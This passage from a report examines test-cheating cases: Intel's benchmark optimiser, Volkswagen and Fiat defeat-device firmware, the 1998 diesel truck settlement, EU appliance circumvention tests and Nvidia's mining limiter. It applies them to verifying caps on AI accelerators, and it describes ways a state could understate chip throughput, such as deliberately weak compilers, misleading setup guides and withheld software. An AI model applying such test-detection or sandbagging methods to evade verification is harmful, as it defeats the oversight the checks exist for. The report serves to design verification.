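| Overall score, all cores | 16,786 | 17,705 | +5.5% |
| Scalar instructions, HDR test | 220 billion | 84.6 billion | −62% |
| Vector instructions, HDR test | 1.25 billion | 18.3 billion | 14.6 times as many |

The scalar and vector instruction counts together fell by more than half, but the total instruction count fell by only 14%, so most of the instructions in this test must belong to neither group.

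Primate Labs concluded that the tool had replaced scalar instructions, which work on one value, with vector instructions that work on eight. The instruction counts fit this very well. The tool removed about 135 billion scalar instructions, which would take about 17 billion vector instructions to replace, and the vector count rose by 17 billion. So the HDR test got faster because the processor did the same arithmetic in larger batches, and there is no sign in the counts that it skipped any.

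That supports Intel's main defence. According to TweakTown's *Intel's iBOT does more than code rearrangement*, Intel said that the tool skips no instructions and involves no reverse engineering. Intel also said that the program's output stays the same. The claim about instructions cannot be literally true, because the instruction total fell by 14%, but it holds if Intel meant that the tool skips no work. Intel also told reviewers about Geekbench in advance. The tool is off by default, and users have to open an "advanced" view to switch it on. HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results* concluded from this that Intel was not trying to cheat. Nubia's phones, by contrast, switched automatically into a fast mode that their owners could not turn off.

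Intel was less open about how the tool worked. Its public documentation described only reordering a program's code, but Primate Labs found a conversion it called "significantly more sophisticated", according to PC Gamer's *Geekbench says enabling Intel BOT paints an 'unrealistic picture' of CPU performance*. A reviewer who relied on the documentation would have misunderstood where the speed came from. PC Gamer's writer had told readers a week earlier that the tool essentially reordered instructions.

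The tool recognises a program by its checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. Changing any part of the file changes the checksum, so this match is much stricter than a phone's list of app names. Geekbench 6.7, released in April, gained nothing from the tool. Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6.7* (2026) also announced that the new version could detect whether the tool was running and would mark results obtained with it as invalid, so the company no longer needed to put the same warning on everybody's results. Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench 6.7 adds Intel BOT detection to spoof out 'unrealistic' CPU scores* reported that the site's own extensive tests had found the tool largely consistent, so the dispute was never about whether the speed was real.

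### Where optimisation ends

Any good compiler contains knowledge of particular programs, because its engineers test it on programs and improve what runs slowly. SPEC has tried harder than most publishers to write down what they may do. Under the rules that SPEC (2020) set for CPU 2017, publishing a result amounts to claiming that the methods behind it:

- produce correct code for a wider class of programs than the benchmarks,
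- make that wider class faster,
- have the vendor's recommendation for such programs, and
- are generally available, documented and supported.

SPEC also requires testers to be able to claim credibly in public that an optimisation would benefit some real applications. They may not use the names of a benchmark's files, variables or subroutines in the compiler's settings. If SPEC thinks a tester has broken the rules, it can demand a new test or a more general version of the optimisation. SPEC admits that it is sometimes hard to draw an exact line between a legitimate optimisation that happens to help its benchmarks and one that targets only them.

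Intel's xalancbmk optimisation failed the second condition, in SPEC's judgement. The Binary Optimization Tool is harder to classify. It speeds up real games, and Intel (2026) had added more of them by June. But as PC Gamer understands it, Intel's engineers must tune each program separately, so the gain on one program is weak evidence of how much an untuned program would gain. The score also leaves out the time that the tool adds at launch, which for Geekbench was 40 seconds on the first launch and two seconds on later ones.

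The underlying disagreement is about what a benchmark should measure. Primate Labs built Geekbench to have the same mixture of well and badly tuned code as ordinary software, and complained that the tool measured "peak rather than typical performance". One could reply that photo processing is a natural job for vector instructions, and that a benchmark which barely uses them understates what the chip can do. Both views are reasonable, and SPEC accommodates both with two scores. Its "base" score requires common compiler settings for all the programs in a suite, while the optional "peak" score lets the tester tune the settings for each program.

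For AI accelerators, the tuned score is probably more realistic than the untuned one. While a laptop runs hundreds of programs that nobody has tuned for its processor, a large AI cluster may spend months on one training run, so its owner has good reason to tune the software for that run, and such narrow optimisation is normal.

SPEC requires that whatever speeds up the test should speed up other programs too. A verifier enforcing a cap on computing power would need the converse, that whatever speeds up real work should also be switched on in the test. Commercial benchmarks have had little reason to include such a rule, although critics accused Intel of making its compilers produce slower code for rivals' chips. SPEC's conditions limit how aggressively a tester may optimise, but a tester could meet them with settings that hardly optimise at all.

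### Defeat devices in diesel firmware

Cheating by a compiler can be seen in the compiled test program, but a device can also contain code that detects a test and changes how the whole machine behaves. The best-documented examples come from cars. A diesel engine is run by a small computer called the engine control unit. Its built-in software, or firmware, decides how much fuel to inject and how hard the pollution controls work. Cleaner exhaust uses more fuel or wears out parts, so a carmaker gains if the controls work fully only during the official test. Emissions law bans systems that do this, which it calls defeat devices. The most notorious offender was Volkswagen, whose cars in some cases emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

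In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues looked for the defeat device code in the EDC17, a Bosch control unit used by both Volkswagen and Fiat. Bosch wrote the software, and each carmaker adjusted it to its models by setting stored numbers. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch had created the defeat devices in both companies' cars and that the carmakers had switched them on.

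Volkswagen's device was in a part of the code labelled the "acoustic condition". An official emissions test is run on rollers in a laboratory, and the driver follows a published schedule of speeds, which fixes how far the car should have travelled at every moment. The firmware stored pairs of curves that set upper and lower limits on distance over time, and many of the pairs fitted a known test. The controller kept its test settings while the car stayed within at least one pair of limits, and switched to its road settings once the car had strayed outside all of them.

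The controller treated every drive as a test until it could rule that out. Mistaking a road trip for a test meant a little extra fuel use or wear, but mistaking a test for a road trip could have exposed Volkswagen. A chip that hid its speed in the same way would start slowly and speed up only after detecting something no inspector would do.

Firmware for the VW Passat dated December 2014 had additional curves that were looser than the earlier ones. To avoid matching too many ordinary trips, the code ruled out a test on these curves if the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second, since a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to turn. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

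After working out one device by hand, the team wrote a program, CurveDiff, to search for others. Without running the firmware, CurveDiff translates the machine code back into readable instructions and traces where each value comes from and where it goes. Many legitimate functions use the firmware's standard routine for looking up a point on a stored curve, so CurveDiff searches for two calls that look up the same moment on different curves and feed into one check of whether a third number lies between the results. It then extracts the curves and compares them with published emissions tests, after converting each test's speeds into distances. A test matches if its course lies between the two curves, leaving out the last 10% because some of the firmware stopped checking shortly before the end.

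A stored outline of the American city-driving test is hard to explain away because it is useful only for recognising that test, whereas there may be good reasons for an engine to react to temperature or running time.

The team ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images, which are complete copies of a controller's software, and it finished analyzing 924. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of these, or 44%. At least one pair of curves was active in 333 of them, and in the other 73 the stored numbers were set so that no journey could match. In at least 268 images, the acoustic condition could also affect the system that sends exhaust gas back through the engine to reduce nitrogen oxides, and under the stored settings it did so in 247. The researchers used whatever images they could get, so the 44% is not an estimate of the share of Volkswagen's cars with a defeat device.

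The analysis took less than two minutes on average, at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers. Roller tests also don't reliably reveal such code, because it is designed to make the car pass them. Kirill Levchenko, who co-wrote the study, said in a UC San Diego news release that this kind of testing "is just not enough anymore".

CurveDiff finds only devices built like Volkswagen's, though. The team found no test curves in the firmware of a Fiat 500X. By reading the code and Bosch's documentation, they instead found two sets of rules for cleaning the part of the exhaust system that traps nitrogen oxides. Bosch's documents labelled one set "homologation", meaning official approval, and the other "real driving". The homologation rules stopped applying 1,600 seconds after the engine started, about as long as a standard test lasts, and the car then cleaned the trap less often. Fiat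 Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, and a timer arguably isn't one, although it has the same effect.

Reading code shows what a machine could do, but someone still has to check whether it does. Felix Domke, who also co-wrote the study, had earlier extracted the firmware from his own Volkswagen Sharan and found the acoustic function in it. According to a transcript on Amara of his talk, he confirmed the finding by driving the car through the test cycle while logging its data.

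### Access to the software

These investigators succeeded partly because they could get the software. Server makers worldwide had Intel's compiler, and anybody with a suitable laptop could install the Binary Optimization Tool. Without help from Bosch, Contag and colleagues took firmware from a Volkswagen website for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who modify their engines. Those enthusiasts also traded Bosch's confidential documents online. If a government builds an accelerator for its own data centres, there would be no repair shops or hobbyists to get the software from, and the verifier would see only what the state chose to show.

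A state could have legitimate reasons to refuse an inspection, since its compiler may contain trade secrets and its firmware may have weaknesses that a rival intelligence service would like to find. A state that agreed could still hand over a clean copy and run something else, so the verifier would need proof that the software it had read was the software on the chips. A checksum would help, because any change to the file changes it, but the verifier would have to obtain it from the running chip without relying on that chip's own software.

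Deliberate underperformance may also leave little evidence, because a weak compiler lacks good optimisations, whereas Volkswagen's firmware contained curves that should not have been there. An inspector would have to notice what was missing from the compiler and then show that the state had a better version elsewhere.

Counting instructions is more promising here, because the mathematics of a test workload determines how many multiplications it needs. If a chip with vector instructions runs the workload mostly with scalar ones, the verifier can ask why without seeing the compiler's source code. But Primate Labs relied on an emulator that Intel publishes for its own processors. For a secret chip, the state would have to supply the emulator or the on-chip counters, and the verifier would have to trust them.

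The verifier could use its own compiler instead of the vendor's. The blog jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026), for example, tested an Intel processor on SPEC's newer suite with GCC, a free compiler whose code is public. This works because Intel documents its instructions and outside programmers have spent decades adding support for them to GCC. Nobody outside the state would have done that work for its secret accelerator, and a hastily written compiler would produce slow code, giving the chip the low rating a cheating state wants.

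An agreement could instead rate any chip with closed software at its peak specification. A state whose chips achieve half the utilisation of an H100 would then use up twice as much of its cap as it would under an accurate test, unless it opened its software to inspection.

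## Comparing laboratory results with results in ordinary use

A verifier who cannot inspect a chip's software could still measure how fast the chip works for its owner. Investigators have tested engines and household appliances this way, measuring them in normal use and comparing the results with those from official tests.

Cars suit this method because a gram of pollution per kilometre means the same in a laboratory and on a road. The simplest comparison is a ratio:

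road-to-test ratio = emissions per kilometre on the road / emissions per kilometre in the official test

Regulators usually divide by the legal limit instead, which gives a smaller number whenever the car passed its test comfortably.

Driving a car on the road changes almost every laboratory condition at once, including speed, temperature, trip length and steering wheel movements, whereas renaming a benchmark changes only one detail. A car that runs clean only in the test will pollute more on the road, so the investigator doesn't have to guess which signal its software uses to detect the test. But the investigator can't tell which of the changes caused the difference, or whether anybody intended it.

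### Diesel trucks and the 1998 settlement

In June 1998 the US government accused several makers of heavy diesel engines of programming them to pollute more on the road than in official tests, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested truck engines on a cycle that simulated stop-and-go city driving. At highway speeds the engines used a fuel-saving mode that produced more smog-forming nitrogen oxides, according to Truckinginfo's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines*. Up to 1.3 million trucks, built over ten years, had these engines, according to DieselNet.

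Long-distance trucks spend much of their time at a steady highway speed, which the city cycle left out. Software in these engines that reacted only to highway driving would therefore pass the official test every time, without having to recognise it.

Seven companies, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled that autumn. They agreed to spend more than $1 billion, including an $83.4 million civil penalty, which the Department of Justice called the largest in the history of environmental enforcement. They also agreed to meet the 2004 emissions limits 15 months early. The department forecast that the settlement would prevent 75 million tons of nitrogen oxide emissions.

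The companies continued to deny that they had polluted illegally. They also said the EPA had known, according to Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*. A difference between road and test emissions could not settle this argument, because it would look the same whether an engineer had tuned the engine to beat the test or only to save fuel on the highway.

The 1998 settlement did change how regulators test engines. *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software* (Kappanna, 2015) traces American in-use emissions standards, which limit what an engine emits during normal work, to that settlement. Enforcing these standards requires instruments that can travel with the vehicle. Kappanna was one of the West Virginia University engineers who put such instruments into Volkswagens.

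### The West Virginia road study

The Volkswagen study began in November 2012, when Horiba, which makes emissions instruments, approached the university team. The client was the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation that wanted road measurements of diesel cars sold in the United States with European engines. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000 (slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

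For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars using portable emissions measurement systems, which sample the exhaust as a car drives. Multiplying the concentration of a gas by the exhaust flow gives its emissions in grams per second, and dividing total emissions by the length of the trip gives grams per kilometre.

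One car had a lean-NOx trap, which stores nitrogen oxides and needs regular bursts of fuel-rich exhaust to clean it. The other two injected a urea solution into the exhaust to break the gases down. The team drove all three on five routes in California: a highway between Ontario and Los Angeles, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. They also drove one of the urea cars nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

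The California Air Resources Board then tested two of the cars in its laboratory on FTP-75, the official American schedule of driving speeds. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Pollution control | Road emissions as a multiple of the limit | Emissions in the official test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Lean-NOx trap | 15 to 35 | 0.022 g/km, half the limit |
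| Volkswagen | Urea injection | 5 to 20 | 0.016 g/km, about 40% of the limit |
| Another maker's car | Urea injection | At or below 1, except about 10 on the mountain road | Not tested |

Both Volkswagens emitted well below the limit in the official test, so their road emissions were an even larger multiple of their laboratory emissions than of the limit. The car with the trap emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory, and the one with urea injection roughly 14 to 54 times as much.

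Thompson and colleagues had ruled out several innocent explanations. They read each car's diagnostic computer before the tests and found no faults. All three cars had covered fewer than 15,000 miles, too few for their catalysts to have worn out. The team also compared the portable instruments with the laboratory's equipment. Cold engines usually emit more nitrogen oxides. The official cycle includes a cold start, while the road tests all began with a warm engine, so this difference should have lowered the road results.

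Emissions also varied between routes and trips. The car with the trap emitted between 19% and 90% more nitrogen oxides while burning soot out of its particle filter. The Volkswagen with urea injection averaged six times the limit on the long trip, but stayed below it on some flat stretches at a cruise-controlled 120 km/h. The third car emitted ten times the limit on the mountain road and met the limit everywhere else. A tester using only the mountain road might therefore have suspected all three cars, while one using only flat highway might have cleared a Volkswagen.

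Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested, which they called Vehicles A, B and C, because the sample was too small to support claims about a whole technology. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The ICCT also commissioned a wider comparison, ICCT (2014), which combined the American results with European ones for a total of 15 diesel cars, 97 trips and about 6,400 km. A larger sample helps to separate one maker's behaviour from problems common to all diesel cars.

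### The signals Volkswagen's software used

On 18 September 2015 the EPA alleged in a notice of violation that Volkswagen's 2.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 contained a defeat device. California sent its own letter, and both regulators opened investigations, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. A second EPA notice in November covered 3.0-litre engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the total at about 590,000 vehicles. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

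The road study had revealed a problem but not its cause, which Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Department of Justice explains. In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. Supervisors realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would want to buy. Their engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wrote software that recognised the speed schedules of the published American tests.

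In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the Audi function was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning its only purpose was to beat the official driving cycle. The engineer said they could not use it in its existing form in the United States. When others objected that autumn, a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

The software recognized the test mainly by the car's speed over time. Contag and colleagues found that the firmware implemented this check with distance curves. The method works because the test schedule is public and a driver in ordinary traffic is unlikely to follow it by accident.

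Volkswagen's test-detection software also sometimes mistook ordinary driving for a test. In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. The company's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road and that this was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. After engineers explained this, two supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it.

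The engineers then decided to start each car in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. This reversed the logic Contag and colleagues found in the firmware, which kept the car in test mode until its movements ruled out a test. The engineers also added the steering wheel angle as a second signal, and a supervisor approved this change in April 2013.

Audi cheated on emissions tests by programming its 3.0-litre engines to inject less urea solution on the road than in a test. This allowed a smaller urea tank, a larger boot and longer intervals between services. Customers noticed these benefits but had no way of noticing the extra nitrogen oxides.

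Volkswagen's customers gained from the weaker emissions controls, as truck owners had gained from lower fuel use, so they would have had little reason to complain even if they had known. Detecting the cheating took an outsider with instruments. A state whose accelerators ran faster than their official rating would also have no reason to complain, and it would control who could test them.

### New tests and tolerance factors

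A week after its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told car makers it was adding evaluations to its testing to look for possible defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). Volkswagen's software recognised published test cycles, so such evaluations help only if makers cannot predict them.

The United States already had more checks than Europe, according to a comparison by ICCT (2015). American regulators repeated the tests of about 15% of vehicles and could order tests on cars taken straight from the assembly line. Makers also ran about 2,000 tests on cars that had covered 16,000 or 80,000 km. In the EU, regulators did not repeat makers' tests in this way, and only some member states checked cars in use, without legal consequences. Volkswagen still sold cheating cars in the United States from model year 2009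 onwards, because cars that can recognise a test will pass it however many of them the regulator tests.

The EPA issued its second notice, on the 3.0-litre engines, about five weeks after announcing the extra evaluations. The notice initially alleged cheating in model years 2014 to 2016, and within weeks Volkswagen admitted that every American 3.0-litre diesel since 2009 had the device. This is some evidence that the wider checks worked, but regulators who had just caught one Volkswagen engine would probably have examined the others anyway.

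The EU added a road test to its approval process. It had been working on one before the scandal, and almost all the groups that supplied European data for the ICCT's 2014 comparison belonged to the European Commission's working group on the subject. Under the real-driving emissions rules, a new model of car has had to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments since September 2017. The car may emit more than the laboratory limit by a set tolerance, which the rules call a conformity factor:

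permitted road emissions = conformity factor × laboratory limit

Road tests at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the EU limit for nitrogen oxides, and the multiple fell to 1.43 for new models from January 2020. The limit for diesel cars is 0.08 grams per kilometre, so a car could emit 0.168 grams on the road under the first multiple and about 0.114 under the second. The margin allowed for the lower accuracy of portable instruments and, in the early years, gave makers time to adapt. The rules also restrict the temperature, altitude and style of driving for a valid trip, because an ordinary car could fail on a steep enough climb.

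Both Volkswagens in the West Virginia tests would have failed even under the generous first factor. On each of the five routes, both cars emitted at least five times the American limit, or about 0.22 grams per kilometre, well above the 0.168 that the factor allowed.

A tolerance of this size would be too loose to enforce a cap on computing power. If a verifier accepted any chip whose throughput in real use was at most 1.43 times its throughput in the rating test, the chip from the earlier example would pass, because its true rating of 0.8 is only 1.33 times its tested rating of 0.6. Its owner could keep a third more capacity than the cap allowed without triggering an investigation. The tolerance can be this loose for cars because some of them exceeded the limit many times over, but a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents would gain a great deal from a few per cent more capacity.

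### Household appliances and the ANTICSS project

After the diesel scandal, the EU paid for a project to find out whether makers of other products also cheated in official tests. The project, ANTICSS (Anti-Circumvention of Standards for better market Surveillance), ran from 2018 to 2021 with 19 partners from eight countries. It dealt with the rules on energy efficiency and energy labels, the coloured scales on products such as refrigerators and washing machines.

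Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021) describes a project whose team contacted 278 experts from manufacturers, regulators, laboratories and consumer and environmental groups, and received reports of 39 suspect cases. Of these, 21 turned out to be duplicates, ordinary violations or legal behaviour. The other 18 covered eight product groups: dishwashers, washing machines, tumble driers, ovens, refrigerators, televisions, air conditioners and space heaters. The team bought and tested three models from each group, 24 in all.

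Six of the 24 models showed "a kind of circumvention behaviour", according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's summary in CORDIS, the EU's research database. Oeko-Institut, the German institute that led the project, classified only one of the six, a dishwasher, as outright circumvention. It classified the other five as "borderline", meaning the favourable result could also occur in a customer's home, but only in theory or rarely. These results do not indicate how common cheating is on the market, because the team picked models that somebody had reported or that had the suspicious feature, and favoured those with high efficiency ratings.

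#### How the team designed its tests

The team kept the official procedure and slightly changed only the condition it suspected a maker had exploited. Repeating the official tests unchanged would not have worked, since a manipulated appliance would pass them. Measuring appliances in people's kitchens would have introduced too many differences, because one household washes two plates at a time and another fills the machine.

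| Condition in the official test | What a maker could exploit | Modified test |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range of room temperature or voltage | Software recognises these conditions | Vary them slightly |
| A few fixed loads | The machine performs best at exactly those loads | Use loads in between |
| The laboratory follows the maker's instructions | Special instructions improve the result | Use the appliance as customers receive it |
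| Factory settings | Settings that never return once a user changes them | Change a setting, reset it and test again |
| Separate runs for energy use and performance | The machine saves energy by performing badly in the energy run | Measure performance during the energy run |
| A fixed number of runs | The machine becomes less efficient afterwards | Continue past that number |

The team did not try the last of these. For the others, it needed a rule for when a difference was large enough to matter, so it used the allowances that EU regulations give officials for small deviations when they check a product's declared figures. If the modified result differed from the official one by more than the allowance, the team investigated why.

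These tests can change a real feature of the work, such as the weight of the laundry, whereas renaming a benchmark changes only a label. They also change fewer conditions at once than a road trip does, so a large difference is easier to trace to a cause. However, the team never formally checked whether its modified tests gave repeatable results or were directly comparable with the official ones. It relied on its experts' judgement that small changes to the procedure would not normally produce large changes in the result.

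The team tested whether washing machines and tumble driers contained hidden software or sensors that recognised the laboratory's room conditions, which was the suspected method closest to Volkswagen's. It varied those conditions and found no sign of this in any model. It tested only a few models, so others on the market could still do this.

#### A washing machine that preferred certain loads

One washing machine did behave strangely. The official test measured it at full load (10 kg) and half load (5 kg). The team also tried other weights in the 60°C programme.

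| Load | Energy used per wash |
|---|---|
| 3 kg | 0.67 kWh |
| 4 kg | 0.63 kWh |
| 5 kg (official half load) | 0.55 kWh |
| 6 kg | 0.95 kWh |
| 6.5 kg | 0.92 kWh |
| 8 kg | 0.88 kWh |
| 10 kg (official full load) | 0.81 kWh |

Increasing the laundry load by 20%, from 5 kg to 6 kg, raised energy use by 73%. Below each of the two official loads, the machine used more energy as the load got smaller, although a smaller load should normally need less.

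Oeko-Institut considered two explanations. The maker may have tuned the machine to work best around the two official weights, which would also benefit customers washing about 5 kg. Or the machine may have weighed the laundry and switched to an economical programme only for the exact test loads. The measurements did not show which explanation was correct, and the project recorded the model as borderline.

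Inspecting the machine's software might have settled the matter, but the effect on its energy label is the same either way. Two measurements are misleading when a machine's consumption jumps between them. A chip rating based on only two or three batch sizes (the number of inputs a chip processes together) would have a similar weakness.

#### Special instructions for the laboratory

Most of the manipulation ANTICSS found did not involve products detecting a test. Under the official standard for dishwashers, laboratories had to follow the manufacturer's instructions on installation and use. This rule helps prevent damage to the machine and makes results easier to repeat, but it also lets the manufacturer set some of the test conditions.

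One dishwasher had a declared capacity of 16 place settings. To reach that number, the laboratory had to take out the third rack, split the cutlery basket in two and move other parts. Only test laboratories received the instructions for these changes, which were not in the customer manual. The machine held only 12 settings when tested as it came from the shop.

| | Maker's instructions | As delivered |
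|---|---|---|
| Place settings | 16 | 12 |
| Energy per setting | 47.2 Wh | 60.9 Wh |
| Water per setting | 0.68 litres | 0.91 litres |

The machine used nearly the same total energy and water in both tests, but its use of each per setting rose by 29% and 34% because it was washing fewer dishes. The energy class stayed at A+++, so the instructions had improved the capacity figure on the label but not the class.

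An inspector who read this dishwasher's firmware would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because a technician made the alteration by following written instructions. A state could similarly lower an accelerator's measured throughput by sending the verifier a setup guide that specified a low power limit or an inefficient way to divide the work among chips. Under ANTICSS's approach, the verifier would test the chip in the configuration its normal users run, and would need to identify that configuration without relying on the guide.

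An oven maker used a subtler method. Laboratories measuring an oven's volume had to remove any parts that its user instructions called unnecessary for normal operation, and one model's manual included a yoghurt recipe that required the cook to take out the shelf guides. The laboratory therefore removed them and measured 71 litres, while the team measured 62 litres with the guides in place. A larger volume improves the calculated efficiency, although in this case not by enough to change the energy class. The team called the model borderline because customers had received the same instructions as the laboratory, even though few people bake without shelves.

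Another oven benefited from the order of the test's two steps. The laboratory first measured the energy needed to heat a wet brick, which stood in for a piece of beef. Then it opened the door, removed the brick and measured the temperature of the empty oven. In economy mode, the oven stayed near the required 190°C for only about 20 of the first step's 54 minutes, then fell to 89°C. After the door opened, it reheated and held the correct temperature through the second step. The door or a timer may have triggered the reheating. Customers using economy mode would probably get the same drop in temperature, so the oven may not have been detecting the test.

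One refrigerator saved energy by switching off its screen after 24 hours without a door opening. The official test involves no door openings, so it measured the refrigerator with the screen off, which in an ordinary household happens only when people are away on holiday.

EU product regulations issued since 2019 ban appliances that detect a test and automatically change their performance. The ban did not cover the dishwasher's sheet of instructions, and Oeko-Institut recommended extending it to manual alterations, pre-set alterations and products that perform well only for a short time after purchase. It estimated that the behaviour the project had found could lose between 395 and 5,982 terajoules of energy savings a year. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how many similar products are on the market.

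### When a difference is evidence

To conclude from results in ordinary use that an official test was wrong, investigators must show that the two sets of conditions were comparable. To conclude that somebody cheated, they must also show why the results differ. The West Virginia team went much of the way toward showing comparability by ruling out faults, cold engines and bad instruments, but the plea agreement and the firmware analysis were needed to establish that Volkswagen had acted deliberately.

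The comparison would be harder for AI chips. Their utilisation varies so much in real use that it is normal for a chip to deliver less on a real job than in its rating test. A verifier would instead look for a chip that delivers more in real use than in its test. This has fewer innocent causes, since a badly written program or a slow network can only slow a chip down. The likely ones are that the owner's engineers have improved the compiler since the test, or that the real job suits the chip better than the test workloads did.

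The unit is another obstacle, because a chip's rating is relative to an H100 running the same program, whereas a kilometre is the same for every car. A verifier who wanted to calculate a rating from ordinary use would therefore also have to run the owner's real job on an H100.

The state may refuse to hand over its real job, which could involve a secret model. The verifier could instead measure an H100 on a similar program, but any difference between the two programs adds error. Even a perfect comparison covers only the jobs the verifier observes, and a state could run its fastest jobs at other times.

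Under American law, regulators don't have to prove that an engineer meant to cheat on emissions. The plea agreement describes a defeat device as a feature that makes the emissions controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect, with a few exceptions. The main exceptions are for conditions that the official test largely covers, for protecting the vehicle from damage or accident, and for starting the engine. Manufacturers must describe and justify each feature that weakens the controls when they apply for approval.

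An agreement on chips could work similarly. If a chip ran faster on a comparable job than in its official test, the verifier could raise its rating to the higher figure. Whether the cause was an improved compiler or a deliberately slow test, the state would have more computing power than its declaration indicated. The cause would matter only for deciding whether to impose a penalty.

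## Cases where performance was lowered or understated

Most people who cheat on official tests want a good score, so examples of anyone seeking a bad one are scarce. The closest examples come from several fields. Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they recognised one kind of work. Two phone makers secretly slowed popular apps, and Intel settled a complaint that its compiler held back rivals' processors. Between the world wars, governments understated the size of their warships. Motor racing handicaps faster cars, so teams have a reason to hide their speed.

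### Nvidia's hash rate limiter (2021–2022)

Some cryptocurrencies pay people, called miners, to run their computers through an enormous number of trial calculations called hashes. A miner's income depends on the hash rate, usually given in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). Graphics cards were good at mining Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reports that one top-end Nvidia card could earn about $15 a day in early 2021. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, and shops ran out.

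On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced that its next card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. Nvidia's Matt Wuebbling (2021) wrote in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver would detect "specific attributes" of the mining algorithm and limit the hash rate, so that more cards would reach gamers. On the same day, Nvidia launched a separate range of mining cards without display outputs.

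Smith and Cutress pointed out that Nvidia also had commercial reasons. When an earlier mining boom ended, miners sold their used cards to gamers, which hurt Nvidia's sales of new ones. The mining range had no display output, so its cards would be no use to gamers and would never compete with new gaming cards.

#### How the card recognised mining

Ethereum mining is easy to identify because it consists almost entirely of random memory reads, and its speed depends on how fast the memory responds. Games and most other programs behave differently. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, had not seen the mining limiter slow anything else on the RTX 3060.

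Renaming the mining program would therefore have made no difference, because the driver detected the type of work rather than the program's name. The limit also took a few minutes to start, so a one-minute test would have measured the full speed. Notebookcheck's *The Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060's Etherium mining limit has been bypassed* gives a rate of 25 MH/s with the limit active and 45 to 50 MH/s without it.

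Nvidia confirmed in PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* that it did not limit the cards it had already sold. It could hardly have done so, because their owners could have kept using the old drivers.

#### The claimed link between driver, chip and firmware

A limit that exists only in a driver is weak because the driver is a file on the user's computer. Smith and Cutress predicted that miners would need to crack only one version of the driver and could then use it on every RTX 3060.

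Nvidia replied that the driver was not working alone. Its spokesman Brian Del Rizzo described "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" (the firmware stored on the card), according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

Nvidia published few technical details, but the scheme relied on digital signatures. A company signs a file by using a secret key to calculate a number, the signature, from the file's contents. The card can check the signature without knowing the key, and it rejects the file if the signature doesn't match the contents. If a miner edited the driver to remove the limit, the old signature would no longer match, and only Nvidia could make a new one.

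A signature proves who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. It says nothing about how the software behaves.

#### The driver Nvidia released by mistake

In March 2021, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia gave software developers and members of a Windows testing programme a new driver that lacked part of the card's mining limiter. Two hardware sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, installed it and found that their cards mined at full speed.

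Nvidia said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but copies were already on other websites. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the cards accepted the driver because it had a valid Nvidia signature. It had no expiry date, so miners could use it indefinitely.

Part of the limiter survived, including the driver's check on the width of the connection between the card and the computer. Mining machines often hold many cards on narrow connections, while gaming computers usually have one card on a wide connection. The check depended on how the card was connected, so it would have worked whatever program was running.

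A week before the mistake, there had been reports that Chinese miners had defeated the limiter. The miners turned out to be mining another currency, Conflux, which the limiter did not cover, so their cards ran at full speed.

#### How long the limiter lasted

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made versions of three faster cards and issued a revised RTX 3060. The new cards' firmware did not work with drivers older than a certain version, including the one Nvidia had released by mistake. Cards that miners already owned kept their old firmware.

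Nvidia told buyers about the change. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the three faster models would carry the words "Lite Hash Rate" on the box and in shop listings, because earlier copies of the same models had no limit. Nvidia did not limit its most expensive card, the RTX 3090, whose price made it less popular with miners.

Miners worked on the new version too. The largest effort came from NiceHash, a company that makes mining software.

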